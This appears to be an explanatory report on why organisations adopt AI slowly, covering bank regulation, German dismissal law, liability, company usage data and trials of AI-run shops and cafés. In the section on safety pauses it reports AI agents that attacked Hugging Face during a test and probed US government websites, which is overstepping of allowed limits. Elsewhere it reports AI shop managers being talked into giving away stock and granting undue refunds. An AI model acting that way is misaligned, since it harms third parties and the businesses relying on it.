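American banks also have guidance on checking the models they use. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (April 2026), issued jointly with two other regulators, replaced a 2011 framework and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Banks should generally validate a model before they first use it, by checking its design, its limits and how its predictions compare with real outcomes. In an urgent case, a bank can use a model before validating it if the bank limits that use or watches the model more closely. The regulators also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance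 for Banks* (2026).

The new guidance is not binding, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, which it describes as novel and rapidly evolving. An American bank can therefore look up how to validate a conventional credit model, but must work out for itself how to satisfy an examiner if an AI agent makes its lending decisions. This may lead confident banks to move faster and cautious ones to wait for further guidance.

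Strict oversight seems to slow the reorganisation of work more than it slows the first use of AI. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues interviewed managers at 27 Australian operators of communications, energy and water services. Regulation kept official adoption cautious, yet 26 of the 27 organisations reported that staff used public AI tools without permission. One manager estimated that close to 80% or 90% of people did so. The one organisation that didn't report such use had blocked unapproved tools early and comprehensively. Nobody reported agents working unsupervised or AI in safety-critical operations.

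The percentages are rough because they reflect what managers believed their staff did. If they are broadly right, regulation had left these operators with many staff using AI but little change in how work was organised. An organisation also learns little from hidden use, because an engineer who drafts reports with a forbidden chatbot has good reason not to tell colleagues how well it works.

### A German bank that closes its loan department

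Suppose the bank with 40 loan officers decides in January 2027 to close their department and have AI approve or reject its consumer loans. The bank has 600 employees at the site. It plans to dismiss 36 of the officers and keep four to handle objections, check samples and oversee the system. The table shows one possible order of events.

| Step | Months | Length | What sets the length |
|---|---|---|---|
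| Build the system and test it on old loans | 1–4 | 4 months | Estimate |
| Agree on the software with the works council | 1–4 | 4 months | Estimate |
| Run a trial in which officers confirm each decision | 5–10 | 6 months | Estimate |
| Negotiate the closure and the social plan | 7–10 | 4 months | Estimate |
| Hear the works council on each dismissal | 10 | 1 week | Law |
| Wait after notifying the employment agency | 11 | 1 month | Law |
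| Let notice periods run | 11–17 | Up to 7 months | Law |

The steps would take about 26 months if done one after another. Because some overlap, AI starts deciding loans in November 2027 and the last officers leave at the end of May 2028, 17 months after the start.

The bank can build the software while it negotiates with the works council, but it needs the council's agreement before the trial, because the trial records how each officer's decisions compare with the AI's. It can discuss the closure during the trial, but the council may reasonably ask to see some results first, so the table shows those talks starting two months in. The hearing on individual dismissals takes up to a week and can run alongside the talks.

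German law requires the bank to notify the employment agency when it plans this many dismissals. The dismissals cannot take effect until a month after the notification, and the agency can extend this wait to two months. The wait adds no delay if it falls within a longer notice period. The statutory notice period is one month for an employee with two years' service and seven months for one with at least 20 years, though contracts and collective agreements can set longer periods. A bank whose staff mostly joined recently could therefore finish several months earlier than one with long-serving staff.

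The negotiations are the least certain part, because the law sets no deadline for them and a dispute may go to the conciliation committee. If agreement on the software took ten months instead of four, every later step would be delayed by six months and the last officers would leave after 23 months. Dismissed employees have three weeks to challenge their dismissal in court, where the bank must show that their jobs have disappeared, that it had no suitable vacancy for them and that it chose fairly between comparable staff. A bank can avoid some of these disputes by paying people to leave voluntarily.

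The table also assumes that the bank does not use the AI's estimates to calculate how much capital it must hold against losses. EU law would normally require the bank to get its supervisor's permission before doing so.

The AI Act gives the bank a reason to finish on time. A high-risk system in service before 2 December 2027 is subject to the Act's high-risk duties only if its design changes significantly after that date, as Legal 500 explains. On the schedule above, the bank would finish a month before the deadline. If it misses the date, it must first assess the system's effects on fundamental rights, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. It would also need technical documentation. Calling the AI a preparatory tool would not exempt the bank, since Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III* shows that a system in one of the Act's listed high-risk areas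 always counts as high-risk if it profiles people.

A bank that deploys its system before the deadline has a reason to avoid a major redesign, which could bring the system under the rules. If AI improves quickly, the bank could be at a disadvantage several years later, still using a design from 2027 while a competitor that had accepted the rules from the start could replace its system whenever a better one appeared.

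An American bank could dismiss the same 36 people without giving 60 days' notice, since both the federal and the Californian rules generally apply only when at least 50 people lose their jobs. The German bank has to pay some of its officers for seven more months, but those months come after AI has taken over the decisions, so they add to the cost of the change without delaying it. The ten months before that are entirely estimated, and the negotiations don't lengthen them if they finish before the software is ready and the trial ends. German employment law could therefore delay the bank's savings much more than it delays the bank's use of AI.

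### Fear of liability

Companies may also delay adopting AI because they do not know who would pay for its mistakes. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) reported in November that some were putting off major changes for this reason. Peck gave the example of a bank that might have to pay when a rogue agent used a customer's account to buy something the customer didn't want. Rob Hornby, co-chief executive of the consulting firm AlixPartners, told her that companies that thought they might be liable were "just stopping the activity".

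The report rests on one executive's remark and gives no count of companies. Hornby's firm also makes money helping companies reorganise, and he said it was getting much more of this work. Companies may therefore have been stopping particular uses, such as agents that spend customers' money, while going ahead with others.

Under the EU's Payment Services Directive, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. If a customer gives an agent access to her account and it buys the wrong thing, she could say that she never agreed to the purchase, and the bank could reply that she authorised the agent.

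Like directors unsure whether they may rely on AI's advice, the bank may wait for a court to settle the question. Suppose that letting agents make payments would earn the bank €2 million a year, and that the agents' mistakes would cost customers €5 million. The bank thinks there is a 50% chance that a court would make it cover those losses. If it starts now, it can expect to lose half a million a year:

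2 − 0.5 × 5 = −0.5

The bank therefore waits for a ruling. If the ruling goes its way, it starts late, having lost €2 million for each year of waiting. Otherwise it never starts, which is better for everyone because the mistakes cost more than the service earns. A clear rule would have settled the question at once either way. The wait can also be long, because no court will rule until some bank takes the risk and ends up in a dispute.

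The EU has settled part of the question for manufacturers. Its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so people can claim compensation for injuries and property damage from defective software without proving negligence. The directive doesn't help this bank, because an unwanted purchase is neither an injury nor property damage.

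### Rules that speed adoption up

A law can make companies act sooner if it tells them what they have to do. Under California's SB 947, for example, an employer that follows the notice rules does not have to follow similar rules in most other California laws. A union and an employer can also agree to waive SB 947 entirely if their contract gives workers other protection from algorithmic management. A large employer with a cooperative union could settle its obligations in one negotiation.

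Postponing a regulatory requirement can help or hinder adoption. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems in areas such as lending and recruitment were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, so a few days before that date an amending law moved the rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. The move to December 2027 gave companies with a finished system 16 more months to put it into service before the rules applied, but companies waiting for the standards still had to wait.

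Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU delayed its rules for high-risk systems but kept their excessive demands. She is largely right about a bank that plans to start in 2028, since most of the duties it will face are unchanged. Her criticism applies less to companies that can start before the deadline, because their systems may stay outside the high-risk rules for years.

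The same amendment delayed a measure that could have made adoption easier. Member states now have until August 2027 to set up the required regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new AI under a regulator's supervision, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A sandbox could let the German bank find out what the regulator expects before building the whole system. The amendment also simplified documentation and lowered fines for companies with fewer than 750 employees and a small enough turnover or balance sheet.

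A waiver goes further and suspends a rule for one company. In January 2026, Utah's Department of Commerce announced a trial in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. State law lets the department relax rules temporarily while it collects evidence. The system can renew about 190 common drugs for patients with chronic conditions, but not controlled substances. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the AI can renew drugs in that class without review.

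Waivers can therefore remove a licensing barrier in months. They also produce evidence about whether the rule was necessary. But renewing a prescription that a doctor has already judged suitable is much easier than making a diagnosis, and a waiver applies only in the state that grants it. Other states might allow AI renewals after seeing Utah's results, but those results would be little help in deciding whether AI should start a patient on a new drug.

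### Health care

Medicine is subject to almost all of these rules. Regulators approve devices, professional boards license doctors, and courts award damages for malpractice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, estimates that approval, integration and training add three to five years to adoption in health care.

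Only the first of those items is purely a matter of regulation. A hospital that received approval tomorrow would still have to connect the AI to its patient records and teach its staff when to distrust it, so the estimate doesn't mean that deregulation would save three to five years. It still suggests that health care could reorganise years after industries with lighter rules, even if the same model were equally good at the work in both. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that safety rules limit the speed of diffusion.

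In his February 2026 interview with Amodei, Patel worried that a patchwork of state laws would deprive people of much of AI's benefit. He mentioned a Tennessee bill that would have made it a crime to train AI to give emotional support. Amodei called that bill dumb, but he opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws with no federal rules to replace them, because of dangers such as biological weapons. He thought regulation in rich countries has trouble stopping a product that is clearly better and very profitable.

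That may be too optimistic where the people who would lose money also help make the rules. Claims adjusters have no professional body to protect them, but doctors and lawyers have long influenced who may do their work. California's new restrictions on both professions came while AI was improving rapidly.

Amodei was more worried about new medicines, because he expected AI to discover drugs faster than the approval system could handle them. He wanted regulators to move faster when a drug's benefits were obvious. Suppose a regulator can assess 50 drugs a year and AI raises the number of applications from 50 to 150 a year. After two years, 200 drugs would be waiting, and the next one would wait four years for its assessment to begin. Faster research would then lengthen the delay between discovery and use, unless the regulator hired more staff or used AI itself.

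### Rules and pauses that slow AI research

Regulation can also delay the start of the lag by slowing AI research, though existing rules have probably slowed it little. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. These duties take staff time but don't normally delay model training.

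Developers' own safety pauses interrupted research more directly in 2026. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had stopped training its latest models after finding that agents had probed US government websites.

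None of these pauses was legally required, though a government could require something similar. How a pause affects the lag depends on what else it delays. In the insurer example, the lag is 30 months, starting in March 2028. If a pause delays only that starting date by three months, the lag falls to 27 months and the insurer still changes on the same day. If the pause also delays AI that can handle claims, the redesign may happen three months later too, which would keep the lag at 30 months.

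Pauses of a few weeks make little difference to a lag measured in years. METR found faster progress at Anthropic over a period that included the company's own pause. Pauses would have to be much longer, or happen often, to change an estimate of the lag by a year.

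## What companies have changed so far

By late 2026, about a fifth of American companies used AI somewhere in their business. Far fewer had redesigned their work around it, and companies outside the technology industry showed little sign of higher profits or productivity. An insurer can count as an AI user even if its adjusters never open the tool it bought, so figures on access, use, redesign and results can differ widely.

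### Access to AI

The broadest figures on access come from the US Census Bureau, which regularly asks a sample of about 1.2 million businesses whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. About 18% said yes in November 2025 and about 22% in July 2026. Yu and colleagues report that in late April 2026 the share was 19.8%, and 23.0% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months. If the share kept growing by half a percentage point a month, half of all businesses would use AI by early 2031, though new technologies rarely spread at a constant rate.

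Comparisons with earlier years can mislead because the Bureau changed its question. Until October 2025, it asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, and 10% of businesses said yes. The jump to 18% a few weeks later must have come mostly from the new wording, because the share had risen by only 4.0 percentage points in a year under the old question.

The survey also counts a business with five employees the same as one with fifty thousand. In late March, 35.3% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, the highest rate of any size group. The rate in the information sector, which includes software companies, was 45%. The question doesn't cover how much a business uses AI, so a business could answer yes because one manager drafts letters with a chatbot. But the person answering may not know about unauthorised use of the kind that Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found at Australian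 infrastructure operators.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence for the Federal Reserve Board, mostly in June. They found that adoption was growing rapidly, but that most firms did not use AI very intensively, if at all.

### How much employees use it

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed the accounts of organisations that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large employers. The amount of text ChatGPT produced for them, measured in tokens, grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among organisations that already had the product in June 2025, it grew about fourfold. These existing customers therefore accounted for about half of the growth: for every 100 tokens in June, the total rose by about 600, and their share of that rise was about 300.

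The researchers looked at a sample of 17.4 million messages sent by staff at 1,764 organisations, six months after each had adopted the product. Early-career employees sent many more messages than senior ones, and marketing and communications staff sent more than executives. Most of the most frequent users therefore don't decide how their company organises its work. A junior adjuster, for example, can use ChatGPT to draft a letter to a customer but can't remove the requirement to have it approved.

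An automated classifier also sorted 8.7 million of the messages by task. The most common tasks were writing, communication and summarising information, but people also used ChatGPT for legal work, finance, planning and data analysis. Nearly all the text came from ordinary chat rather than agents. So up to March 2026, employees at these organisations were mostly getting help with parts of their existing jobs.

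American listed companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise were larger and more valuable than those that didn't, and spent more on research and on functions such as sales and administration. This fits the idea that a company benefits sooner from a technology if it has already invested in skills and procedures. But the comparison is rough, because Chatterji and colleagues could not tell whether the other companies used a competitor's product.

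All the researchers were OpenAI employees or paid contractors. They had far better data than any survey could collect, but only on a single product. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of use, since a newer model may write a longer answer to the same question. The study doesn't cover whether the extra use made any of these organisations more productive.

### Companies that have redesigned their work

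Surveys by consulting firms suggest that large companies are introducing agents faster than they are preparing for them. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. In a Deloitte survey (2026), only 16% of respondents said their processes were ready for agents, while 74% expected to redesign half of those processes within four years.

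McKinsey and Deloitte both sell help with reorganising, so they benefit when executives think their companies are behind. The 74% figure also reflects plans, and reorganisation plans are often delayed. McKinsey's figure doesn't measure how much companies have changed either, because a company can scale up an agent that does one step of an otherwise unchanged process.

AI suppliers give similar accounts. Steve Hasker of Thomson Reuters, which sells an AI product for lawyers and accountants, told VentureBeat that the tools were ahead of customers' ability to change. He thought law and accounting firms would need another 18 months to catch up. This is one executive's guess, and it assumes that the tools change little while the firms reorganise.

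Companies are more cautious in their annual filings, because American law forbids materially false statements in them. Yu and colleagues used an AI model to rate the filings of S&P 500 companies, and judged that 11% had integrated AI deeply into their business by 2025. Another 10% used it in producing goods or services, and 18% showed no sign of using it. The first two groups together had made up only 5% in 2022.

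Even the 11% may be too high as a measure of reorganisation. Meta receives the top rating partly because AI is central to its products, which doesn't show whether its accounts department works differently. But some companies may have reorganised without describing it in a document for investors. The paper's figures on technology firms are also hard to reconcile. It gives one of the top two ratings to 62% of 76 technology firms, or about 47. That is roughly half of all the companies with those ratings, but the paper reports two-thirds.

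Interviews show more clearly what redesign involves. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), three of the company's economists conducted 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude. The companies included dental practices, haulage companies, law firms and investment funds, according to Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026). The most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising jobs. At the companies that seemed to have gained most, employees took on wider responsibilities, so one person or a small team handled a whole process. Software developers, for example, also helped design the product and talked to customers. People whose tasks AI had taken over moved to work it could not yet do.

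Few of these companies had dismissed employees. Only two had abolished a job completely because of automation, so that someone lost their position. Five had dismissed people who refused to use AI, and ten had hired people because of it, mostly to introduce and support the technology. Two-thirds said they were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI. TechRadar's *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks* puts reduced hiring much lower, at 11%. It also reports that 6% had cut contractors, whereas Qubit counts nine companies, or 16%. TechRadar's percentages may refer to the roughly 300 separate uses of AI that the economists catalogued rather than to companies.

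Contractors fared worse than employees. One financial company ended its contracts with well over a hundred overseas data processors and developers. To outsource a task such as reviewing contracts, a company has to describe it precisely enough for a stranger to do it. An AI agent needs the same instructions. The company had in effect already done part of the redesign, so it could replace the contractors without much change to how its own employees worked.

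Automating employees' work was harder. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, lists how often the people interviewed mentioned various obstacles:

| Obstacle | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Amount of AI output that people have to check | 49 |
| Resistance from staff | 43 |
| Need for expert checks and testing | 42 |
| Scepticism from customers | 13 |
| Regulation | 4 |

One company hoped to use AI to avoid 90% of the hiring it had planned for processing applications. After the automation, staff needed only two minutes to check an application, but they kept spending more than ten. At another company, managers had to withdraw an agent already in use because of resistance. Experts were often reluctant to help build a system that might replace them, and one person compared helping to digging one's own grave.

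Employers also don't automatically benefit from the time their employees save. One manager complained that his staff used the ten hours a week that AI saved them to walk their dogs. A company can turn those hours into more output only if it finds out about them and gives people something else to do. But some companies made matters worse by trying to find out. One department head checked each morning how much each person had done in each hour, and a manager elsewhere described a "panopticon effect", named after a prison design in which guards can see every inmate.

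The low count for regulation seems to conflict with evidence that legal rules slow adoption. The sample may explain the difference, since a company that regulation had kept from using AI would not have been an Anthropic customer. TechRadar points out that the sample also leaves out companies that tried Claude and gave it up, and the economists described it as unrepresentative. It is therefore most useful as evidence of what happens after a company starts using AI seriously. The number of mentions also measures only how common an obstacle is, not how many months of delay it causes.

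### Software development

The effects of AI are clearest in software, because companies adopted it early there and output is easy to count. A study of 802 developers by He and colleagues (2026) found that the number of code changes they merged rose to 2.09 times its baseline. Code review had become the constraint. The count is more reliable than developers' own impressions, but a merged change can be anything from a corrected spelling mistake to a new payment system.

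Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the study, downloads did not rise to match.

Amdahl's law suggests why the gain shrank on the way to users. An increase of 180% means that coding went 2.8 times as fast. If coding had made up 36% of the work on a release and nothing else changed, releases would come out 1.3 times as fast:

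1 / ((1 − 0.36) + 0.36/2.8) ≈ 1.3

On these assumptions, even instantaneous coding would raise the number of releases by only 56%. To raise it further, a company would have to speed up testing, review and decisions about what to build. The 36% is only illustrative, because it is based on the largest increase, 180%, which may not be typical. The software makers may also have put more into each release, but downloads did not rise, which suggests that users did not value the additional work much, at least at first.

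Anthropic has gone further than most companies, and its figures show the same pattern on a larger scale. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the average engineer there contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions in September. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The baseline periods differ, and a model may write more lines than a person would for the same purpose, but code output seems to have grown far more than the pace of progress.

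*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents that staff work with interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Output per person rose outside engineering as well, with sales staff closing more deals and the company processing more contracts. The researchers tracked the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools, so the increase did not come just from hiring better people. However, employees may also have adopted the tools when they had more to do.

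People then became the constraint. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Claude's sessions came from agents waiting for a person. The median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Staff responded by building tools to monitor their agents. Managers began to put more weight on judgement and autonomy when hiring, and junior jobs made up a smaller share of technical recruitment.

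Anthropic has therefore changed who does the work and who checks it, which is what redesign means for the insurer. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a leading indicator for other companies. However, it may be a poor guide to how fast they can follow, because it doesn't pay customer prices to use Claude. At those prices, its internal use since April 2026 would have cost more each month than it spends on staff, excluding the shares it gives them. An insurer would be unlikely to spend as much on AI as on wages before knowing what it would get in return.

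### Profits and productivity outside technology

Companies often report favourable returns from AI. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* surveyed more than 500 technical leaders in late 2025, and 80% said their investments in agents were already producing measurable economic returns. Technical leaders usually choose or run these systems, so many were in effect evaluating their own work, and Anthropic itself sells agents. McKinsey's August survey found that only 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as a year earlier, although the share of large companies scaling up agents had risen by 13 percentage points over that year.

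The two results are compatible. Suppose an insurer with $1 billion in revenue spends $2 million on agents and saves $3 million in wages. The head of claims can truthfully report a measurable return of 50%. But the net gain of $1 million raises the insurer's profit margin by only 0.1 percentage points, and the claims from a single bad storm would hide an increase that small.

The published accounts of large companies show little financial benefit from AI so far. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote that AI had produced "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech", according to Peck. Revenue per worker and profit margins had been flat at S&P 500 companies other than the seven largest technology firms. Slok added that companies outside the technology sector were pulling back.

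His data don't establish that AI had no effect. Large gains at a few dozen companies would barely move an average over almost 500, and nobody knows what margins would have been without AI. Yu and colleagues found that companies that used AI deeply had higher profit margins but not higher revenue per employee. Together, the two analyses make it unlikely that ordinary large companies had made big gains by 2026, but small gains remain possible. The claim that companies are pulling back also doesn't fit well with the Census figures, at least up to July.

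At a private dinner that Peck attended, one human resources executive described inheriting a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of what the company had got for it. Others said they might have to redesign whole workflows to benefit from AI. Brian Elliott of the consulting firm Charter told Peck that individuals at almost every company had reported gains that did not appear in company or even department results. He added that AI had made writing code faster without speeding up decisions about what to do with it.

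The recruiter Jeff Christian said that boards were losing patience and that some companies were replacing 20% to 30% of their senior executives because those executives could not lead the change. He earns money from finding replacements, so his figure may be too high. New executives might delay a redesign, since they first have to learn how the company works.

The national statistics show little effect either. Carollo and colleagues concluded that AI had so far had only a small effect on American productivity growth, and they attributed the recent acceleration to causes that predated the spread of generative AI. If only a fifth of companies use AI, and most of those use it lightly, a large national effect would be surprising. Measured productivity might also understate some gains while companies reorganise, as the J-curve describes.

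### What the revenue of AI companies measures

Companies' spending on AI has grown much faster than any results they can demonstrate. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports, from the company's amended share prospectus, that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. The first-quarter figure in the table is derived from the nine-month total of $33.24 billion in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

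| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Increase on previous quarter | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | | |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | $6.8 billion | 144% |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | $5.4 billion | 47% |

Much of the growth came from existing customers. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that the same customers spent about nine times as much as before. If that applies to all customers over a year, the quarterly spending of those already paying in the third quarter of 2025 rose from $1.4 billion to about $12.6 billion, or three-quarters of the latest quarter's revenue. The number of customers who had spent at least $100,000 in the previous 12 months rose from about 950 to 11,900.

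These figures show that thousands of companies have moved beyond small trials, and Amodei could cite them as evidence of rapid diffusion. But revenue measures only what companies buy, and a company can buy a lot of AI without reorganising. Suppose one insurer keeps its approval process and gives each of its 500 adjusters an AI agent that costs $2,000 a month to run, for a total of $12 million a year. A second insurer redesigns its procedure so that a cheaper model settles 500,000 small claims a year at $2 each, for a total of $1 million. The supplier earns twelve times as much from the first insurer, although it has changed less.

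Revenue also depends on price. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Without them, revenue would have grown by 52%. Lower prices can make redesign more attractive, so slower revenue growth doesn't necessarily mean slower change in business practice.

A few large buyers can also distort the total. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that two customers, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, accounted for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. Microsoft sells software to other businesses. If it builds Claude into that software, its payments partly reflect its customers' use and are weak evidence of how Microsoft organises its own work.

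The prospectus gives two accounts of how AI spreads within a company. In one, people who have found Claude useful recommend it to colleagues, and its use expands from individuals to teams and then to the whole organisation. In the other, which Peck quotes, "the natural resistance to change within organizations" is an obstacle to Anthropic's growth. Both can be true of the same insurer, because adjusters may recommend a tool that saves them typing but resist a redesign that abolishes half their jobs.

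A company preparing to sell shares has good reason to list anything that might reduce its sales, particularly if it has committed about $895 billion, mostly to computing. The statement about resistance is therefore weak evidence of how much resistance matters. Anthropic's interviews support the statement, because only the volume of checking came up more often than resistance. But in a survey reported by The Information's *The Briefing*, 281 readers of a technology news site ranked employee resistance last among the barriers to using agents. They reported technical, security and organisational problems, and many said their organisations had struggled to find uses that would pay off soon.

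The difference may come from how far each group had got in adopting AI. Anthropic's customers had already found uses worth paying for, and some had begun to change people's jobs. Many of the readers' organisations were still looking for a use, so their staff had less to resist. If so, resistance should become more common as more companies move from buying AI to redesigning their work.

Resistance does not explain why Anthropic's growth slowed in the summer, because resistance was presumably just as strong in the spring, when revenue more than doubled in three months. thezvi attributes the slowdown mainly to competition, since users disliked several of Anthropic's models and OpenAI had released an impressive one. He also mentions claims that companies use less AI during the summer. He expected growth to recover by the end of the year because Anthropic's newest model was better. A customer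 that switches from Claude to a competitor lowers Anthropic's revenue without changing how much AI it uses or how it organises its work.

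## Whether new companies built around AI can avoid the delay

By late 2026, most established companies that bought AI had not reorganised around it. A new company can organise its work around AI from the first day, so business practice could also change by replacement. Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, a start-up that sets up businesses for AI agents to run, told executives in June that the danger to them came from "AI-first companies that basically have no humans in them at all". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reported the remark. The argument has three premises:

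1. A new company has no old processes to replace.
2. AI makes it cheaper to start and run a company.
3. Competition from such companies forces established ones to copy them or close.

The argument also assumes that AI can already do the work. A new insurer can avoid much of the adoption lag, but it faces the same capability gap as an old one.

### Starting without old processes

A new insurer has no old claims system to replace, no department to abolish and no staff who fear they are training their replacements. At first, it therefore has little of the inertia that slows established firms.

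But a new company also lacks the lessons that older companies have built into their procedures. Without managers who approve every large payment, for example, it might never notice that one faulty make of boiler had caused many leaks. New companies are fragile for many other reasons. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, about a fifth of new American businesses close within a year and about half within five.

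### Businesses run by AI

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs set up Project Vend, a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, to test whether AI could run a business. In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers' messages. Andon Labs' staff filled the fridge and acted as the wholesaler.

Anthropic reported that the shop lost money, most sharply when Claude bought metal cubes and sold them for less than they had cost. For a time, Claude also told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude only promised to keep the request in mind. After an employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of customers were staff, Claude announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it brought them back within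 days.

The second phase used newer models and better tools, including customer records and a display of what each item had cost. Anthropic added an AI "chief executive" and an agent that designed clothing and other merchandise, and opened machines in New York and London. Weeks with losses largely disappeared, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). A person still had to confirm purchases, and people delivered goods, stocked the shelves and handled problems with customers.

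One of the most effective changes was to make Claude follow procedures, such as checking a product's price and delivery time before quoting them, so even a tiny new company needed some bureaucracy. The AI chief executive helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it was added, but it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses. For example, both were ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions, which a 1958 American law forbids, until an employee stepped in.

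Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters run a machine. They talked the AI into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). In a test with about 25 Fortune journalists before the June conference, Andon Labs' agent was harder to fool and rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper. But it lost track of orders when dozens arrived at once, recorded some items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before the event. Petersson still told Lichtenberg that he doubted humans could do much better at running a vending machine, though he gave no accounts to support this.

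In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. It signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna, an agent that ran on Claude, $100,000 and a company credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes the staff greeting customers and restocking the shelves. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay.

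The shop lost about $13,000 in its first weeks, the Ukrainian site bzh.life reported, citing Bloomberg. By September, Luna's $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, according to Slashdot. The early description of the shop as "reportedly profitable" in Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026) was therefore probably wrong. Luna calculated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even. If that figure means sales, it is too low, because rent is about $250 a day and a clerk on the city's minimum wage costs over $150 for an eight-hour shift. That would leave less than $100 for stock, computing and the second employee.

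SFist (2026) reported that Luna also scheduled nobody to work on opening day. In August, the shop dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. Andon Labs had to tell Luna to look up the policy and reconsider the employee's position. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. One clerk said it was "almost like I'm running the store" with an AI that has a checklist.

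Andon Labs had also opened a café in Stockholm in April. Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, managed the ordering, finances, supplier contracts, menu and hiring, and applied for the food permits, while baristas prepared the food. By mid-May, the café had taken $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. Some of that went on setup costs, but Mona had also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves. On some days it ordered bread too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, relays that Mona bought 120 eggs although the café had no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded.

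An Andon Labs employee blamed the repeated orders on Mona's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. When an old order dropped out of the window, Mona had no record of it. Luna's lost attendance policy looks like a similar failure. Both failures support Patel's claim that AI models lack something employees have, though a better system for storing and finding notes might fix much of the problem.

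These trials are a harsh test in some ways. Andon Labs ran them partly to discover what would go wrong, and its founders did not expect Andon Market to make much money. A human manager with the same rent and budget might also have lost money in the first five months, and newer models may do better. But when Andon Labs offered its software to other companies in September, it acknowledged that the businesses running on the software were still losing money, according to the Russian technology site iXBT. The trials give established companies little reason yet to fear competitors without people. A small team that uses AI for most of its work is a more realistic threat.

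### What AI saves a new company

AI already does some of the work of starting a business. Mona arranged electricity and internet access, advertised jobs, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. These tasks might take an inexperienced owner weeks, but they are a small part of what a café costs. The saving depends on how much of the total cost is work that AI can do:

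saving = (share of costs that AI can affect) × (reduction in those costs)

Suppose AI halves the cost of office work. A software company that spends 80% of its budget on such work would save 40%. A café that spends 10% on it would save 5%, minus the price of the AI. A reporter for SFGate found that revenue at Andon Market was far below the cost of running Luna.

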